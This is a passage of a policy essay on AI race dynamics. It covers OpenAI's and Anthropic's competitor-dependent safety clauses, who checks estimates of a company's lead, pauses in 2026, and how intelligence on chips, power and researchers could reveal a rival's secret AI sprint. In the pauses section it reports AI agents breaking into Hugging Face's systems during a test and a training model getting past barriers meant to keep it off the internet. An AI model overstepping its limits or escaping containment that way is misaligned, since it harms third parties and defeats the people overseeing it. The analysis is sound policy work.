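OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may not last.

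OpenAI's clause is less prone to the errors of the missile gap than Anthropic's, because it depends on something a rival has already done. Outsiders can test a released model and try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic has to forecast what its rivals will soon be able to build, the kind of judgment American analysts got most wrong. But OpenAI could still misjudge a rival's safeguards, since outsiders cannot easily see how a company monitors its users.

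OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, at which it could create a new kind of threat, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. This rule does not mention competitors.

### Who checks the estimates

Anthropic's policy sets out no separate procedure for deciding whether the company has a significant lead. The company's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models would pose the risk anyway, the report must explain what Anthropic knows about those rivals. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.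 Their approval is a real check on the decision, but they would probably rely on the company's own estimate of its rivals.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for one. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their view of the company's reasoning. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the company has decided. They could point out that the company's evidence about a rival was thin, but they would have no special access to the rival.

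At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, which would give outsiders a chance to dispute it. But Anthropic would not have to announce a judgment that it had no significant lead, unless that judgment became part of the case in a Risk Report.

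In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of these tasks involves checking what the company believes about its competitors.

### A six-month error in the estimated lead

A hypothetical example shows how much Anthropic's clause depends on the estimate. Suppose the company is about to finish a highly capable model, and its researchers need five months to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The policy does not define a significant lead, so suppose the company counts any lead over three months as significant. Its rivals keep working while it waits, so each month of waiting shortens its lead by a month.

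| Nearest rival's real lag | Lag Anthropic believes in | Delay the clause requires | Position when the safety work would be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | 5 months | Work done, Anthropic 4 months ahead |
| 9 months | 3 months | None | Anthropic may already have gone ahead without it |
| 3 months | 3 months | None | Anthropic may already have gone ahead without it |
| 3 months | 9 months | 5 months, unless Anthropic learns of its mistake | Work done, but the rival got there 2 months earlier |

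In the second row, Anthropic overestimates its rival by six months, so the clause no longer requires a delay, even though the company could have delayed and kept its lead. It could still choose to wait, but it would do so believing that it was about to lose that lead.

The last row shows the harm the opposite error could do. If the rival released its own model after three months, Anthropic might discover its mistake and end the delay. But the rival might not release the model, because one that can automate research is valuable to a company even when kept private. If the rival was also careless about safety, Anthropic's delay would have protected nobody.

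Even a correct estimate of the lead would not guarantee that the safety work was finished. If the work took nine months and the rival was nine months behind, the lead would shrink to three months after six months of delay. The obligation to delay would then end with a third of the work unfinished.

A six-month error is plausible, since estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differed by that much. But Anthropic's nearest rival is more likely to be American, and Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the clause would seldom apply even with perfect information, unless automated research let one company pull well ahead.

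The same error would not trigger OpenAI's clause, which does not depend on how far behind a rival is.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments make a similar judgment when deciding whether to regulate AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, the New York Times reported that Trump thought a smart president was all AI needed to keep it in check. Trump has also said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

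The argument has some force, because a rule that slows only American companies does not make Chinese models any safer. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its unconditional promise. But how much such a rule hurts the United States depends on the size of its lead, and Trump says the United States leads and will continue to. Under Anthropic's clause, a large lead is a reason to take more time, and Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, also hoped it would use part of its lead to work on safety. If officials oppose rules both when the lead is small, because the country might fall behind, and when it is large, because the country is winning, a better estimate of China's progress will not change their minds.

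According to the blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the wait reduced a lead of that size by its full length, the United States would still be at least three months ahead. A four-month lead, the shortest of the recent estimates, could shrink to one month. A wait that applied to every new model might reduce the lead further, though companies could do other research in the meantime. Two people who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about the proposal only because they estimate the American lead differently.

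### The pauses of 2026

Some companies slowed down in 2026 even though they believed rivals were close. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July. On 7 August it paused internal work on its upcoming model Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August it reported a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes".

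OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber skills. On 20 September a model in training got past the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* it accepted that its new safety requirements would slow its releases. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety concerns.

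Anthropic's delay is a better test of race pressure, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He announced it on 30 November in a sequel to his September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American companies are (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

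These events show that a company that believes its rivals are close does not always give up caution, although the simplest race models predict that it will in a fully decisive race. Beliefs about rivals can also encourage safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said his urgency about safety came partly from the need to prepare for similar developments at other organisations.

But OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing and dangerous incidents, and its framework required a halt at the Critical level. The pauses show that for some weeks OpenAI feared its own models more than its rivals. Anthropic's delay was shorter than the few months that Amodei thinks usually separate American companies, and it began after OpenAI had also lost time. None of the companies is known to have paused for so long that it expected to be overtaken. Nobody can say how much longer they would have waited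 without rivals.

It is also hard to confirm what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. The blog still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic reported a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. It still released new models in September and November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the essay came out, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

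Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June, may be a stronger example. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That estimate is his own, and it depends on how far behind the company's rivals really were.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic needs a lead at all. Amodei's strategy is to set an example of good practice that candidates and customers then demand from other companies. Mowshowitz objects that this means racing to superintelligence to improve safety, which encourages others to race too. He adds that a company can set such an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, a rival's progress gives Anthropic less reason to hurry than its lead clause implies.

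## What better estimates could change

One reader of *Are you really in a race?* objected that a government may be right to sprint even if it cannot tell whether its rival is sprinting. If so, a better estimate helps only when it would change what the government does. An example with invented numbers shows when that happens.

### What information is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is sprinting. If the rival sprints unopposed, the government loses 100. If the government sprints, it loses 20, counting both money and danger, whether or not the rival is sprinting. Doing nothing means an average loss of 30, so the government should sprint even though the rival probably isn't.

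If the government knew for certain whether its rival was sprinting, it would sprint only when it had to, at an average cost of 6. Real intelligence is less reliable. Suppose analysts catch 90 per cent of the rival's sprints but also raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of cases without one. They would raise the alarm in 41 per cent of all cases (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), and sprinting after every alarm would cost an average of 8.2 across all cases. They would miss a real sprint in 3 per cent of cases, adding an average loss of 3 and bringing the total to 11.2.

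| What the government learns | What it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Sprints | 20 |
| The truth, before it starts | Sprints only if the rival does | 6 |
| An imperfect signal, before it starts | Sprints if there is an alarm | 11.2 |
| The truth, after paying half the cost | Stops if the rival is not sprinting | 13 |
| The truth, after paying the whole cost | Has nothing left to save | 20 |
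| The truth at any time, but nobody will stop | Finishes the sprint | 20 |

The German bomb case moved down this table as the war went on. In June 1942 the United States had spent less than one per cent of what its own bomb would cost, but by the time the Alsos mission reported from Strasbourg, it had spent most of the money. When McNamara learned the truth about Soviet missiles in 1961, 600 Minutemen were on order and the other 400 of the eventual force had yet to be ordered. The correction could have saved a good deal, but he went on ordering missiles.

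The value of a signal also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. When analysts in the example raise no alarm, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the rival is sprinting. If losing the race means a loss of 100, the average loss is 5, and the government should hold back. If it means a loss of 400, the average loss slightly exceeds the cost of a sprint, and the government should sprint whatever the analysts say. Groves reasoned much like this in January 1944, when he told Dill that he could not risk accepting the British conclusion as final. If an official thinks a rival's victory would be the end of everything, no fallible intelligence will be reassuring enough to justify holding back.

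The example assumes that the government's sprint has no effect on the rival. If sprinting against an idle rival instead provoked it into a race, at a further cost of 15, sprinting without information would cost 30.5 on average, slightly more than doing nothing. A government that ignores the security dilemma will therefore overestimate the case for sprinting without information.

### Who makes the estimate

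*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most concrete design for an estimating body. It assumes that the American government has taken over the development of AGI, and proposes an intelligence division to follow the progress of rivals, mainly China, and to plan for crises. The division, which could be an office in the Department of Defense, would be strictly separate from the teams building AGI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

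In June 1942 an intelligence office separate from the bomb project would have known no more about Germany than Compton did. But it would have had no laboratory to promote, and it would have had reason to start collecting intelligence at once, more than a year before Groves set up his group. A separate office would have made a greater difference in 1944, when Groves ran both the bomb project and the Alsos mission. He had the most to lose from good news about Germany, and he also decided how much proof that news needed. A separate office could have taken the British conclusion straight to Roosevelt.

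During the missile gap, government rules favoured estimators with a stake in the result. Bird and Bird explain that directives of the 1950s confined the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence and gave military intelligence to the armed services. The Air Force was therefore officially responsible for measuring a threat that its own missiles were meant to counter. The CIA's work on the bomber and missile gaps later helped persuade the government to widen the agency's role.

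Independence alone would not have fixed the 1957 forecasts, because the CIA had no stake in selling missiles and still predicted far too many Soviet ones. Separation can also cut analysts off from people who know how hard the work is. Proctor and Inlow began to doubt the forecasts after asking American contractors what it took to deploy a missile. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report on hazards such as toxic chemicals, which called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. The council did not recommend separate staffs, because they might stop talking to each other. An estimating office probably needs regular access to the builders, but the builders should have no say in its conclusions.

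The United States instead has Clayton serving as both director of national intelligence and AI czar. His Super Intelligence Force also includes the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*. If the report compares American AI with China's, readers will struggle to distinguish Clayton's intelligence judgment from his case for staying ahead.

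### What decision makers see

Decision makers in 1960 saw ranges and dissents. The August estimate put the agencies' three forecasts on one chart, and its summary explained what the differences meant. Through the end of 1960, the Soviet threat would be practically the same under the CIA's and the Air Force's forecasts. By mid-1961, the Soviet Union would be able to damage most American bomber bases in a first salvo under the Air Force's forecast, but to threaten only cities under the Army and Navy's. This is a good way to present a disagreement because it shows readers which differences matter for the decision.

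Showing readers the range of forecasts did not help much, because even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was more than ten times the actual number of Soviet missiles. Readers could also choose the forecast they liked, and Kennedy preferred the Air Force's. In 1957, there was no dissent on the number of missiles to show.

A range is more useful if analysts say how likely each part of it is. In the example above, the government should sprint if the chance of a rival sprint exceeds 20 per cent, the cost of sprinting divided by the loss it prevents. If one agency puts the chance at 25 per cent and another at 40, the government should sprint either way. If the estimates are 10 and 40 per cent, the decision depends on which is right, and the government should pay for more intelligence before it decides.

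Separate forecasts of what a rival could do and what it intended would have exposed the weakness of Compton's 1942 memorandum, which did not address what the German government had decided. In 1957 the analysts admitted that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build 500 missiles, but people remembered the number. A forecast of Soviet intentions printed beside it, marked as a guess, would have been harder to overlook.

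The agencies aroused suspicion when they began to forecast probable Soviet forces instead of possible ones. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap. A week later, Lyndon Johnson opened Dulles's hearing by asking why the government had changed its yardstick. If the agencies had produced both kinds of forecast every year, senators could have seen that the new figure did not replace the old one.

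Forecasts of a rival's intentions can also be falsely reassuring, as American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were in the 1960s. They should therefore include an estimate of how long the rival would need to act on a change of mind. For China and AI, that means estimating how quickly the government could gather the companies' chips and researchers into one project.

### Signs of a hidden AI sprint

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the intelligence division to track the power that Chinese data centers draw from the grid, chip smuggling, and the most important companies and researchers. Power is the hardest of these to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, chiefly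 by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. So a rival could hardly conceal 100,000 such chips in one ordinary building. But the world already had about 500 data centers of more than 10 megawatts, and finding one does not show what it is used for. A state could also avoid the grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce more than 100 megawatts.

The threshold will catch less as chips improve, because each year they do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, computing that needs 130 megawatts today would need less than 10 in about five and a half years. A sprint would probably use much more computing by then, so satellites might still find it, but they would miss projects that used only as much computing as today's.

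Chips are harder to follow than power. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large facilities, so a government that searched thoroughly would do better. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to an owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China. If those drew as much power as H100s, they would need about 1,500 megawatts. Nobody could hide that in one place, but a state might spread it over 150 sites of 10 megawatts each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. Nothing suggests that a secret project holds these chips, but estimators cannot yet rule out one of this size.

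A project's staff may reveal it even if its computers go undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. An intelligence service could watch many of them by name, and a group that stopped publishing, left its employers and moved to the same city would be a strong sign of a secret project. Some might also talk. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Penkovsky volunteered without any such offer. Researchers will become a weaker source of intelligence if AI systems take over their work, because a government can copy those systems and they do not defect.

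No sign would reveal the earliest work, which may need only a few chips. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody knows how to find every cluster that small. Researchers often need far more chips to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and a project becomes easy to see only at that stage.

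Lists of signs work best if analysts write down beforehand what they expect to see and when, as the Hyland panel did with Soviet missile tests. Nobody did this for launch sites in 1957. Inlow calculated how many construction workers the forecast force would need only after the agencies had been predicting such a force for two or three years. If the agencies had done this at the start, the missing workers would have counted against the forecast much sooner. In 1942 a similar list would have included the huge plants needed to make bomb material, whose absence later convinced the British that Germany was not close to a bomb.

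A rival that knows which signs analysts look for can fake or hide them, and analysts can misread genuine signs, as the Allies did with German heavy water. People convinced of a threat can also explain away missing signs, as the Air Force did by blaming poor coverage. Setting a date by which the signs should appear makes their absence harder to explain away, though not impossible.

### Stopping rules and published corrections

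In reply to another reader, Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He compared the Soviet and American biological weapons programs. Officials and industries with a stake in the Soviet program's growth influenced what the government thought it needed. The American program had less support of that kind, and Nixon closed it. A rule for stopping is therefore most likely to work if leaders agree on it before people's jobs and factories depend on the project.

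Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several such rules for a government AGI project. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could briefly halt a training run, and longer halts would need more senior approval. The builders would also have to convince a board at several checkpoints that continuing was safe. These checkpoints would come before and after the main training, before staff use the model, and before it gains new powers. The board would get its legal authority from Congress and could approve continuing only by a large majority.

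All these rules address danger from the AI itself. The five crises for which Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans include China reaching AGI first, but not the discovery that China isn't racing. The board couldn't easily act on that discovery either, because its job would be to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. The project would need another rule requiring the intelligence division to report at each checkpoint whether the rival was still racing, and the President to decide again whether the race justified the risk.

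A rule like that, adopted when Groves took over in September 1942, would have forced a review after the British reported at the end of 1943. It probably would not have stopped the bomb, since the war with Japan gave Roosevelt another reason to finish it. But he would have had to decide openly to continue for that reason, and scientists who had joined because of Germany might have heard about it. In 1961 McNamara could have ordered Minuteman missiles in batches, each depending on the latest count of Soviet launchers.

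People who want to continue can get around a stopping rule by finding a new purpose or by demanding more proof. A rival that knows the rule also has a reason to look idle. A government that follows the rule will sometimes stop when it should not, as in the 3 per cent of cases in the example where analysts miss a real sprint.

Publishing a correction makes it harder to ignore. The September 1961 estimate opened with "a sharp downward revision in our estimate of present Soviet ICBM strength", but it was secret. Kennedy's advisers worried at the time that the public would object to a smaller missile force. An official account of what the agencies had believed, and why they had changed their minds, might have made ordering fewer missiles easier to justify.

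Publishing corrections can also be dangerous. Eisenhower could not rebut his critics without exposing the U-2, and Gilpatric's speech, a correction of sorts, humiliated Khrushchev. In 1944 a public statement about the German bomb would have revealed the American one, although Groves could have told his own scientists what he knew instead of leaving Rotblat to hear it privately. Corrections about AI should usually be easier, because CAISI can publish its tests of a released Chinese model without betraying a spy. But governments will mostly keep what they know about unreleased models secret.

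### Inspectors and agreements on compute

Estimators have to guess less if rivals let outsiders inspect their work. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly placing full-time auditors in AI companies. If evaluators like those now inside OpenAI worked at several companies and used the same tests, they could also tell each company roughly how far ahead it was without revealing anyone's methods. Anthropic could then apply its lead clause using evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

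No arrangement of this kind could have worked against Germany in wartime. The Soviet Union of the 1950s kept a close watch even on visiting foreign communists, so it was unlikely to admit American inspectors. Evaluators in American companies would not make Chinese projects any clearer unless China agreed to something similar.

An agreement to limit computing power could improve estimates more, because checking it would give each side an inventory of the other's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips, since the supply depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could also monitor the chips that each side declared. The main weakness is finding undeclared chips,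 which gets harder as dangerous work needs fewer of them. But if every new chip went into a monitored building, any hidden chips would be old, and they would matter less each year.

Inspectors would still have to learn what the chips were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that measurements such as power draw may show whether chips are developing a model or running a finished one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national laboratory develop such methods outside the secret AGI project, so that foreign scientists could take part. American and Soviet scientists cooperated on verification in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of using seismic waves to check compliance with a treaty on nuclear tests.

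A verified count of launchers would have ended the missile gap in 1957 or 1961 more surely than any reform of the estimates. But Khrushchev was bluffing and had every reason to refuse one, and other governments that gain from being misjudged also have little reason to accept inspection. Governments that do agree to inspections may not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has yet done so.

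### When accurate news speeds a race

Good intelligence can also lead a government to sprint when it otherwise would not. In the example, suppose the chance that the rival is sprinting is 10 per cent instead of 30. Without information, the government should do nothing, because it would lose 10 on average, compared with 20 if it sprinted. With the same imperfect analysts, it should sprint whenever they raise the alarm, which reduces its average loss to 6.4. But it then sprints 27 per cent of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases the rival is idle.

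A more accurate estimate of its rivals could make a government better off by its own reckoning but make the world less safe. This could happen if the estimate leads the government to sprint and it ignores the danger that its sprint poses to other countries. The extreme case would be a sprint to AGI that ended in loss of control.

Even accurate news can speed up a race. The British calculations helped start the Manhattan Project, Sputnik led the United States to hurry its own satellite, and Ord thinks early news about Germany would have sped up work on the bomb.

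Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found such news most dangerous in highly decisive races, also model a race in which the losing developer can cause a disaster. A weak developer then takes more care, since its mistakes matter even if it loses. But each developer gains less from its own caution and so takes less care, and this second effect is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers focus on the leading developers and share safety knowledge with them.

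Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if the American project had to pause because its AI had become too dangerous, the United States should tell China, offer verifiable evidence of the danger if it could, and start negotiating a treaty. Chinese leaders who believed the evidence might pause too, or they might see a chance to take the lead.
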